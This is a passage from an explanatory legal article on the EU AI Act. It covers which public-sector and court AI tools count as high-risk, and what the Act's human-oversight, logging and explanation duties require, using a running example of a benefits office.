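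**Narrow procedural tasks** include sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. In the Commission's example, a system for visa files scans documents, puts them into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and marks exact copies. It would lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them by value, labelled them "useful" or "less useful", or suggested next steps. Ranking documents or labelling them by usefulness involves judging what matters to the decision, which can affect the whole assessment.

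**Improving completed work** means refining what a person has already produced. A tool may correct the language of a finished decision, flag contradictions in it or link its conclusions to the evidence. It may not offer a substantially different answer or change the legal or economic position of the person affected.

A tool that **detects patterns** may have a larger role, because its findings may lead a person to reconsider a decision. The standard example is a system that looks for anomalies in a teacher's grading. A benefits office could use such a system to find decisions in past resignation cases that departed from earlier practice. The system may only compare completed assessments with earlier ones, and may not propose outcomes in live cases. A person must review what the original assessment considered before anyone changes a decision.

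Preparatory tasks, such as indexing and searching, come before the assessment itself. The Commission distinguishes general information from a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. A tool can be preparatory if it refers an official to the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines, but not if it makes a specific recommendation, because the Commission considers that the tool then plays a decisive role, even though the official is free to reject the recommendation.

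If the parts of a system together materially influence individual decisions in a listed use, the Commission assesses them as one system, so providers cannot avoid the rules by dividing it into parts that look harmless. This also applies to agentic systems, in which several AI components carry out linked actions. One of the Commission's examples is a court system that extracts facts from repetitive claims, finds similar past cases and suggests text for the judgment. The component that extracts facts could be exempt by itself, but the whole system is high-risk. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed outputs that materially influence the case.

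### Profiling removes the exemption

The filter never applies to a listed system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. Processing personal data does not by itself count as profiling. The European Commission notes, for example, that simply classifying people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling.

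Summarising the warehouse worker's medical note is therefore not necessarily profiling. If the tool added that she seemed unlikely to stay in any job with night shifts, it would be predicting her behaviour from her personal data, and the provider could not use the filter.

The same rule protects staff. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions could meet the condition on patterns, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who hold the interviews. This could affect offices that want to monitor how their staff use AI. A tool that looks for patterns across completed benefit decisions may be exempt, but not if it builds a profile of each officer.

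### Self-assessment and registration

The provider decides whether its tool meets the conditions, and no authority has to approve that decision in advance. The provider must document its assessment before it places the tool on the market or puts it into service. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the tool's intended purpose and explain why the tool is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone.

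The provider also has to register the tool in an EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept this duty, but the entry no longer has to include a short summary of why the tool is not high-risk or list the member states where it is available. A lawyer acting for benefit claimants can look up which condition a provider relies on, but may not find the reasons there. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The European Union's original text of the Act (2024) puts registrations for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section that the public cannot see.

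Market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, can examine a provider's classification and require the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those rules. These checks come after the provider has made its own decision, and providers have an interest in classifying their tools as not high-risk. The Commission encourages organisations that buy a tool to look it up in the database. A benefits office would be wise to ask for the full assessment too, because the public entry now contains little information.

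### The benefits tool, function by function

The table applies the draft to each function of the officer's tool, as if the provider sold it separately.

| Function | Likely classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves rules | Exempt as preparatory | The tool analyses the claimant's case to answer legal questions about it |
| Summarises the file | Exempt if it only summarises and the officer must review the relevant information in the file | The tool evaluates the evidence |
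| Drafts the reasons | High-risk | The tool only corrects the language of reasons the officer has written |
| Recommends an outcome | High-risk | Nothing, while this remains its intended purpose |

The exemption for retrieval covers general reference material, such as the rules on resigning for health reasons, but not a chatbot that answers an official's legal questions about a particular claim. The European Commission classifies such a chatbot as high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the official remains responsible for the decision. Since an official could type both kinds of question into the same tool, a provider that wants the exemption should limit the tool to general questions in its design as well as in its instructions.

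The closest example for summaries is a system that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. The Commission considers it exempt as long as it only summarises and the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The Commission takes a similar view of a system that transcribes and summarises a conversation with an applicant, if the official took part in the conversation and can check the summary.

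A tool that drafts the reasons for a decision is probably high-risk even if the officer decides first. In an example from asylum law, the Commission exempts a tool that corrects grammar and harmonises terminology in a finished decision, but not one that formulates legal or factual grounds the decision did not state. If the officer types "refuse, no good cause" and the tool writes two pages of reasons, it is supplying such grounds.

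Tools that make recommendations are the easiest to classify. The Commission's example of a high-risk system is one that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, how much they should get and for how long, and then makes a recommendation to a case handler.

A product that combines all four functions is high-risk as a whole. If the office only switched off the recommendations, the product would still be high-risk, because the classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. To avoid this classification, the provider would have to offer a separate product without the drafts and recommendations.

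A tool can also be high-risk even if it doesn't recommend an outcome. The Colorado tool that suggests topics for follow-up questions resembles a preparatory tool, because the officer still has to investigate and decide. But its suggestions come from analyzing the particular claim, and the visa system would lose its exemption if it suggested next steps. If an EU agency used a tool like Colorado's, it would be safer to assume that the tool is high-risk.

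### Search, drafts and checks in court

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers AI systems that assist a judge in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to the facts. A tool can be covered even if it does not recommend a decision. The European Commission gives examples of tools it would and would not count as high-risk.

A keyword search of a case-law database is generally outside the high-risk list, because it retrieves information without interpreting it. A database that also answers searches in ordinary language and summarises published decisions is on the list but exempt as a narrow procedural tool. Its provider still has to document and register it, unlike the provider of a keyword search tool.

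A system that identifies the relevant legal aspects of a case and summarises the text is likely to be high-risk, because it goes beyond retrieval. Software that transcribes a hearing is not on the list of high-risk uses, but this could change if an AI system then summarised the transcript or selected the key arguments for the judge.

A tool that analyses the facts of a case and suggests relevant precedents is high-risk, and the filter cannot exempt it. Modern legal research tools often let a judge paste in the facts and ask for similar cases, so they are likely to be high-risk. A tool that only searches for precedents by keyword or area of law still counts as a search engine.

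A tool that drafts judgments is high-risk too, even when the drafts are for small claims or orders to pay an undisputed debt. The Commission makes no exception for simple cases, because drafting a judgment is so close to deciding the case.

A tool can be exempt if it compares a judge's own finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the judge has not addressed. The tool loses the exemption if it assesses a witness's credibility, determines what happened or suggests how to answer the questions. This is one of the more useful distinctions in the draft guidance because it allows a tool to catch an omission after the judge has formed a view. Similarly, a benefits office could use a tool to point out that an officer's finished decision does not mention the doctor's note.

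The distinction is less convincing for a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence. The Commission places such a tool outside the list, reasoning that it organises material without evaluating it. But if two witnesses give different dates for the same conversation, a tool that lists the conversation under only one date has resolved a disputed fact. A chronology that shows both dates and links to the evidence fits the Commission's reasoning better.

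Under Recital 61 of the Act, AI may support judges but not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the Act but does not create a duty. A tool that advises judges does not become low-risk because a judge makes the final decision, since the Act classifies such tools on the assumption that a judge will decide.

A lawyer for one of the parties can use an LLM to draft arguments without bringing the tool under point 8(a), because the lawyer does not act on behalf of the court. A court-appointed expert may act on the court's behalf, and an AI system intended for that expert's report can then fall under point 8(a).

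### General-purpose chatbots

Many officials can already use a chatbot that its provider did not design for work on benefits or in courts. Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider markets it for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of its intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, and the chatbot is then high-risk.

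Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough to keep a tool from being classified as high-risk. If a provider forbids the use of its chatbot for benefit decisions but publishes an advertisement in which a caseworker uses it to assess claims, the Commission would look at the overall presentation and disregard the exclusion. Any limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across the provider's materials.

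If the provider properly excludes such uses, responsibility can pass to the organisation that uses the chatbot. Under Article 25(1)(c), anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to a benefits office that gives a general chatbot its own instructions, connects it to claim files and tells staff to ask it for recommendations. The office would then have to meet a provider's design and documentation requirements, even though it did not build the underlying model.

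The Act is less clear about an officer who pastes a file into a chatbot on her own initiative. It distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a single unauthorised use looks more like misuse. But if managers know that staff do this every day and plan the workload around it, the office will find it harder to deny that it has given the chatbot a new purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that may settle the question.

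The Digital Omnibus now specifies what help the original provider owes an organisation that becomes the provider in this way, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. However, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, this duty does not apply if the original provider expressly specified that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that protects the chatbot company can therefore leave the benefits office with a provider's duties but without the information it needs to fulfil them.

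Another amended rule may help the office by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its AI models or other components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But a chatbot company that has forbidden the use may refuse to agree. A benefits office should obtain the agreement before it adapts a general chatbot, and choose another product if it cannot.

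### Can a summary be merely preparatory?

The draft treats summaries much more leniently than recommendations, although a summary that omits a doctor's note can determine the result just as surely as a recommendation to refuse. The officer can at least see a recommendation and disagree with it, but she may not know that the summary left anything out.

The Commission has reasons for its lenient view. A summary leaves the legal question to the officer, who can check the summary against the documents. If every possible influence on a decision counted, almost no useful tool could pass the filter, and lawmakers evidently meant some to pass. A summary can also draw an official's attention to something she would have missed in a large file.

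However, this view is hard to reconcile with the Commission's treatment of labels. Marking the doctor's note as "less useful" is a value judgement, so a tool that does this does not qualify as narrow and procedural. Leaving the note out of a summary involves much the same judgement, but the officer cannot see that it was made. The Canadian child welfare study suggests that choosing what to include takes professional discretion.

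The exemption for summaries also depends on the official reviewing the documents. Elsewhere in the draft, the European Commission warns that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring human involvement. The two positions are compatible if the task is already preparatory and the review only confirms this. But the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems do not apply to an exempt tool. A provider can write in its instructions that officials must read the file, and an office can then give each official sixty files a day, too many to review properly. The exemption would no longer be justified, but nobody would have a duty under those rules to ensure that officials review the documents.

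A better test would be based on how the tool selects information. A summary that lists every document in the file, describes each in a sentence and links to the original is close to an index. A summary of the "key points on good cause" requires selecting the facts that bear on the legal question, and that selection is part of the assessment. The final guidelines could exempt the first kind and treat the second as high-risk. The draft does not clearly make this distinction, and a cautious provider should not assume that a tool is exempt because its output is called a "summary".

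### What protects people below the threshold?

A tool that passes the filter is exempt from the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on human oversight, but its provider must still document and register it. Neither duty applies to a tool that was never on the list, such as a simple search engine.

Some general rules apply to both, including the Act's prohibitions and the AI literacy duty. The Digital Omnibus also allows providers and deployers of lower-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. An office could use such data to test whether summaries omit medical evidence more often for some groups of claimants, but is not required to.

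The transparency rules do little for the warehouse worker. People must normally be told when they are interacting directly with an AI system, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* explains that this rule does not cover a tool that only helps a human representative who gives the final response. Internal assistants used by properly trained staff are also exempt. Under this rule, the office could therefore send her a letter based on an AI summary without telling her that it had used AI.

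Providers of systems that generate text must also mark that text as artificial in a machine-readable form. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) notes that people cannot perceive these marks, and that even a visible label does not show whether the content is true. The separate duty to label AI-generated text for human readers applies to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it does not cover a letter to one claimant.

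The filter does not affect the claimant's rights under other laws. Data protection law applies to the personal data in her file whether or not the tool is high-risk, and national law still governs how the office must reach its decision and how she can appeal.

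## What does the AI Act require so that people can oversee such a tool?

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk tool to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and to explain how they can do so. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If the benefits officer's tool recommends outcomes, these duties will apply to her office and its software supplier from 2 December 2027, unless the delay for tools already in service applies. The Act does not require a person to approve every decision, and it sets no minimum review time or minimum share of mistakes that an overseer must catch.

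### The general duty in Article 14

Article 14(1), in the European Commission's edition, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively for as long as it is in use. It mentions "human-machine interface tools", so the provider's duty extends to the officer's screen. A screen that gave her a recommendation and an "accept" button, but no way to open the documents the recommendation was based on, would be hard to defend.

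The second paragraph directs oversight especially at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. Oversight therefore does not excuse a badly built tool. It must also address reasonably foreseeable misuse. The amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, if the instructions tell officers to check each summary against the file, but busy officers will predictably stop doing so, the provider arguably has to design for that.

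Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build a measure into the tool, such as a link from each sentence of a summary to its source document. The provider can also specify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second officer review every refusal. A tool that recommends withholding someone's income needs more of these measures than one that suggests follow-up questions.

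Article 14 does not state whether a human must be in the loop or on the loop. In a guide that is not legally binding, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases, because harm to someone's rights can be hard to reverse. In one of the guide's two running examples, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and AESIA would have an official validate each proposal. Authorities in other member states may be less strict, but a recommendation to refuse unemployment benefit is close enough to the Spanish example for an office to start from the same position.

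### Five abilities for the overseer

The fourth paragraph is the most detailed. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseer is able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
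- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

The officer can understand the tool's limits only if somebody has measured them. She needs to know, for example, how often its summaries leave out a document that matters, and whether this happens more with long files or scanned letters. A notice that the tool "may make mistakes" would not help her much. These limits are hard to state for an LLM because its answers can change with the wording of the request, so an error rate that the provider measured with its own prompts may not hold for hers.

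Monitoring is also difficult because a single officer may see too few cases to recognise a rare fault. Suppose an update causes the tool to leave the medical evidence out of one summary in fifty. An officer who handles ten resignations a week would meet the fault about once every five weeks, and if she noticed it at all, she might take it for a one-off. A colleague who compared summaries with files across the whole office could find the pattern within days. At least one overseer therefore needs to see many officers' cases.

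The duty on automation bias applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as the officer's tool does. A provider could show an on-screen warning. AESIA suggests going further, with a "forced error" mode that makes deliberate mistakes to test whether staff notice them. In its example, the system proposes an amount of aid that does not fit the family's income and needs, and the official must spot the error and enter the right range. The mode is available only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real error.

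For the benefits tool, the planted mistake could be a summary that omits the doctor's note. This omission is probably harder to spot than a wrong amount. Officers who know they are being tested may also look more carefully than usual, so good results would not prove that they stay alert in their everyday work.

Interpreting the output is the ability that an LLM makes most difficult. If a tool produces a risk score, the provider may be able to show which fields raised it. When an LLM recommends refusing a claim, the reasons it writes look like a similar explanation but may not be what produced the recommendation. AESIA recommends counterfactuals, which show how a result would change if a fact were different. For example, the officer could remove a colleague's note reading "probably a refusal" and run the tool again. If the tool then recommended granting the claim, the note might have influenced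 the first recommendation. However, an LLM can also give different answers to the same file, so the tool would have to process both versions several times and compare the results. A provider could automate this, but an officer with sixty files could not do it by hand.

It is unclear how much of this the Act requires. Article 14 refers to the interpretation methods "available", which supports a lenient reading. On that reading, the officer interprets the draft correctly if she knows that it is a proposed justification and checks it against the file. A stricter reading would require the provider to help her find out why the tool recommended refusal. This would protect claimants better when the file contains something that should not affect the decision, such as the colleague's note, because if the draft doesn't mention the note, checking the draft won't show her whether the note influenced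 the recommendation.

A draft European standard on human oversight, listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. In the benefits office, disregarding could mean deciding the claim as if the recommendation did not exist, and overriding could mean recording a grant where the tool recommended refusal. Reversing would mean undoing a refusal that had already taken effect, which requires a way to restart payments as well as a button on the screen.

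A provider can make disagreeing with the tool as quick as agreeing. The provider has less influence over what happens afterwards, for example if managers investigate every override, as under the Nevada plan for unemployment hearings. The officer also cannot correct an omission in the summary if she has not noticed it.

AESIA expects every system to have a means of immediate deactivation and a continuity plan that lets the process recover. A stop button clearly makes sense for AESIA's other example, an insulin pump. The benefits tool is easy to switch off because it produces text only on request, but it is harder to say what a safe state would be for the office, since claims keep arriving and people are waiting for money. The office would need enough officers who can still decide claims without the tool, and a record of the decisions that relied on the faulty version.

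Stopping a tool is more complicated if it is an agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. A tool that could write to employers and suspend payments might leave a claimant with no money and no decision if someone stopped it halfway. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. It also notes that, as of early 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

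The last paragraph of Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer who knows the first one's answer may just agree with it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check where people need it most. Article 14 does not require a second person to verify the output of a benefits tool.

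### What the provider and the office each have to do

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that explain the system's purpose, capabilities, limitations and oversight measures. The benefits office depends on these instructions because it usually cannot examine the model itself. The provider may have a similar problem. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, studied it with developers and compliance staff at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's LLM is legally responsible for the finished system, but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. Gaps in that information make it harder for the recruiter to oversee the tool. The Act requires written agreements between providers and their suppliers, which may help, depending on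 what the suppliers agree to disclose.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the benefits office, as deployer, must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The list does not mention time. An officer with sixty recommendations a day arguably lacks the necessary support, but the office could argue that the workload is its own affair, because the same article preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources in carrying out the provider's oversight measures. This gap is the weakest point in the division of duties, since even a competent officer with full authority can do little in a few minutes per file.

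The Act also does not require the overseer to be the person who signs the decisions. The office could appoint a supervisor who checks a sample of outputs each week. The supervisor would then need the five abilities, while the officer might have only general training. This arrangement would help to find patterns across many cases, but it would do little for a claimant whose file was not in the sample. It would be safer for the office to have the officer oversee her own cases and the supervisor oversee the tool's overall performance.

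The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is weaker than the duty for overseers. A&O Shearman (2026) describe it as an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a particular result. Article 26, by contrast, requires the office to choose overseers who have the necessary competence. A one-hour online course might satisfy Article 4 for staff in general but leave the office without anyone qualified to oversee the tool.

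The office also has to monitor the tool in use. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority and suspend its use. It must also immediately report serious incidents, which include deaths, damaged property and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. For example, if a tool systematically ignored medical evidence from disabled claimants and the result was unlawful discrimination, that could count as a serious incident.

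Monitoring depends on logs, the records that a high-risk system must generate automatically under Article 12. The office must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for benefits decisions, because an appeal can easily last longer. AESIA recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person decided. For an LLM tool, it would also make sense to record the model version, the officer's request and the documents that the tool processed. Otherwise nobody could later tell whether the doctor's note was missing from the file or only from the summary.

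Article 27 requires the office to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the tool. According to Taylor Wessing, this duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. It therefore generally does not apply to a private company that ranks job applicants, even though the company's tool can be high-risk. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it will affect, the specific risks, the human oversight measures and what will happen if a risk materialises. It is also the best place for the benefits office to address whether the officer has enough time to review claims. If the assessment states that an officer will review every relevant document, managers can compare that commitment with the number of claims she has to decide each day.

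Two further duties could expose a badly planned tool before it goes into service. If the Act requires a high-risk system to be registered, a public authority may not use it unless it is in the EU database. An employer that uses a high-risk system at the workplace must first inform the affected workers and their representatives. This duty to inform clearly covers a tool that evaluates staff. It less clearly covers the benefits officer, whose tool evaluates claimants, but her representatives may be the first to ask about the daily target.

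### What the claimant can find out

If the tool is high-risk, Article 26 requires the office to tell the warehouse worker that it is using the tool in her case. This duty applies to deployers of Annex III systems that make decisions about people or help make them. The Act does not require the office to tell a claimant that it used an exempt tool to summarise her file.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when they consider that a decision based on a high-risk system's output has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of benefits does. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

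The office can explain the tool's role in the decision without knowing how the LLM works internally. It could tell the worker that the tool summarised her file and recommended refusal, and that an officer read the original documents and agreed. It can say this honestly only if it has kept the logs and the officer did read the documents. Explaining the main elements of the decision is harder when the officer has adopted the tool's draft, because an LLM wrote the reasons. The worker would need to know whether the officer had checked them, but Article 86 does not clearly require the office to disclose that.

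AESIA goes further in its aid example, where the system itself should be able to explain to a family, in ordinary language, why it denied their application and what would have to change for it to succeed. An LLM can easily write such an explanation, but an official has to confirm it because the family may act on it. If the tool wrongly told the warehouse worker that a second medical certificate would have been enough, she might spend weeks obtaining one.

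### Can the law make people aware of their own bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find little in the legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias. It does not mention algorithm aversion, for example, which is people's tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even after the algorithm has proved more accurate.

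One criticism of the Act is that it places the duty to address automation bias on the wrong party, or on only one of the right ones. Article 14 obliges the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias occurs among the deployer's staff. Psychologists have linked it to how the interface is designed and presents information, which the provider controls. They have also linked it to workload, tiredness, training and whether people have to account for their decisions. Most of these are up to the deployer, which can reduce an officer's daily target when the provider cannot.

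Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 can plausibly be read together with Article 14, so that the deployer must also enable the people overseeing the tool to be aware of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. This seems right, since "necessary training" would mean little if it left out the one weakness that the Act names. But this is their interpretation, and an office could reply that Parliament and the Council mentioned automation bias in Article 14 but not in Article 26.

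Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will treat the duty as a matter of notification and just add a paragraph to the manual, which they consider insufficient because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Providers could also go too far the other way. A provider worried about a fine could fill the screen with so many doubts about the tool's reliability that officers reject good recommendations, which would harm claimants and the office. The Act does not address this danger. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as decision-making power does not shift to machines.

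Enforcing the duty will be difficult. An authority could treat automation bias as evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make people aware of it, but it would first have to prove that the bias occurred. One wrong refusal is not enough, because the officer may have read everything and made the same mistake as the tool independently. Repeating the situation as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that authorities and courts will mostly have to rely on psychologists who review the working conditions, for example by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. A log showing that the officer approved a refusal nine seconds after opening an eighty-page file would be one such sign.

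People sometimes disagree even about which decisions were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a recruitment tool whose provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge it fair. She is not bound by the provider's figure because she has to apply EU discrimination law, which relies more on context. Nobody can say with confidence whether accepting the tool's list was over-reliance. The same uncertainty would arise over "good cause" in a case that no court has considered.

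Leiden University's *Human in the loop* describes a 2026 commentary on Article 14 by Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden. Fink groups the Act's requirements for effective oversight under three markers: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment. She warns that officials can be formally accountable for decisions while lacking the understanding or time to influence them, which sets them up for failure.

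In the benefits office, the officer has authority if she can depart from a recommendation without suffering for it. She has comprehension if she knows where the tool tends to fail. Her environment includes her workload, which Fink's scheme covers but the list in Article 26 leaves out. The three should not be added together, because a high score on one cannot compensate for a low score on another. For example, an expert who has no time to review a case is no more use to the claimant than a novice who has plenty.

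Fink differs from Laux and Ruschemeier mainly in expecting less from efforts to improve how people check a tool's output. Laux and Ruschemeier want to match the duties to the causes of bias and keep the measures up to date with research. Fink doubts that people are good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, and would define the purpose of oversight in advance and give people tasks they do well, such as listening to the person affected. If Fink is right, an office could train its officers, reduce their workload and still get poor results from asking them to verify recommendations. The disagreement is largely empirical, and the answer may differ between a risk score and a summary that an officer can compare with a file.

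### How could anyone show that the oversight works?

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a person to a decision does not ensure a better outcome. An authority that inspects the benefits office therefore needs more than evidence that someone has been assigned to oversee the tool. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two ways to get further evidence: checklists and tests of how well overseers perform.

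A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are inexpensive and familiar, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a recent example. But an office can tick every item and still have officers who miss most of the tool's mistakes. Langer and colleagues add that a checklist can never be complete, since one could always add another item on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

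The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. A provider could also compare two designs of the same tool to see which one people oversee better. Such studies require experts in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not apply in another office. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

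An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose the benefits office plants errors in 20 of 200 past claims. The officers catch 12 of the 20 errors (60%) and wrongly change 9 of the 180 correct recommendations (5%). If the live tool is wrong in just 2% of claims, then at the same rates the officers would correct 12 mistakes in every 1,000 claims and introduce 49 new ones. If the office counted only the errors caught, it would approve this arrangement. It might still defend the arrangement if most of the new mistakes favoured claimants, so it also needs to record whom each mistake favoured.

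Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by testing people's performance when a checklist does not give a clear result. This is sensible for a small municipality that cannot afford regular experiments. For a tool that affects thousands of people's incomes, however, a clear checklist result is weak evidence, and the office should test performance anyway. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because an organisation can always justify its choice afterwards.

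The Spanish guide contains elements of both methods. It lists 32 documentation items for providers and deployers, mostly manuals, requirements and descriptions of governance. For example, the deployer has to explain in writing whether people work in the loop or on the loop. The forced-error mode, which plants errors for staff to catch, is the part that tests the overseers themselves. AESIA recommends it for training and for testing before launch but sets no pass mark, so an office whose staff missed half of the planted errors would have to decide for itself whether to launch the tool.

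The toolkit by Punzi and colleagues is closer to a checklist. It turns the Act's technical requirements for providers, in Articles 9 to 15, into guiding questions for an LLM-based recruitment system. The system extracts information from CVs, converts it into numerical form, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and a recruiter then makes the final decision. Working through these stages can reveal where oversight comes too late. If the first stage misreads a foreign qualification, a suitable applicant may never reach the shortlist, and the recruiter cannot override a rejection she never sees. The researchers leave empirical evaluation to future work, so there is no evidence yet that providers who use the toolkit build systems that people oversee better.

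### The unfinished standard for oversight

Technical standards are supposed to settle some of these questions. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. If the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow the standard are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the quality management standard that came out in October creates this presumption for Article 17. It therefore does not help the benefits tool's provider with Article 14.

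Older guides, including AESIA's, are out of date in referring to the draft prEN 18229-1 for human oversight. The draft originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the version released for comment in May 2026 covers only logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2026), had registered a separate third part in March to cover both transparency and human oversight. The German institute DIN published this part, prEN 18229-3, in August under the title "Human oversight" alone and took comments until 7 October.

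The new draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on overload, awareness of automation bias and testing for that bias. This could bring the standard closer to what Laux and Ruschemeier propose. They want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including biases other than automation bias, so that the measures can change as the evidence does. Ideally, they would have every oversight arrangement tested by experiment, but they accept that requiring this everywhere would be too expensive and suggest a checklist that psychologists have verified instead.

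The draft may do less for working conditions. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes its main audience as organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which mostly means providers. The draft also covers measures that a provider specifies for deployers to carry out, so a provider could state how many recommendations an officer can properly review in a day. But a provider that wants to sell a tool by promising faster decisions has little reason to set that number low.

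CEN and CENELEC have tried to save time by letting six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a positive vote, with a target of the last quarter of 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission on 27 November 2026 to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. The German edition of the oversight draft costs at least €105.20, which is a small sum for a software company but may put off a claimants' advice centre.

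A benefits office that buys a tool in 2027 may therefore have to judge the provider's oversight measures without a finished standard. It can ask for the results of tests in which officers used the tool on realistic files with planted errors, including how often the officers changed correct recommendations. It can also require the provider by contract to repeat the tests after a major model update. If the provider has no results, the office can run a small test of its own before it relies on its officers to catch the tool's mistakes.

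## When do other European laws require a human decision?

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already limits automated decisions about people. Article 22 prohibits organisations from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects solely by automated processing, unless one of three exceptions applies. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, so the benefits office cannot wait until December 2027 to comply. Article 22 can also cover a tool that passes the AI Act's filter, because whether the article applies depends on how the office reaches its decisions, not on the purpose the provider intended. A newer directive on platform work goes further and requires people to make certain decisions.

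### The three conditions of Article 22

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as prohibiting certain decisions in principle, although the article is worded as a "right not to be subject to" them. An office can therefore infringe it even if no claimant objects. The prohibition applies only if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or similarly significantly affects them.

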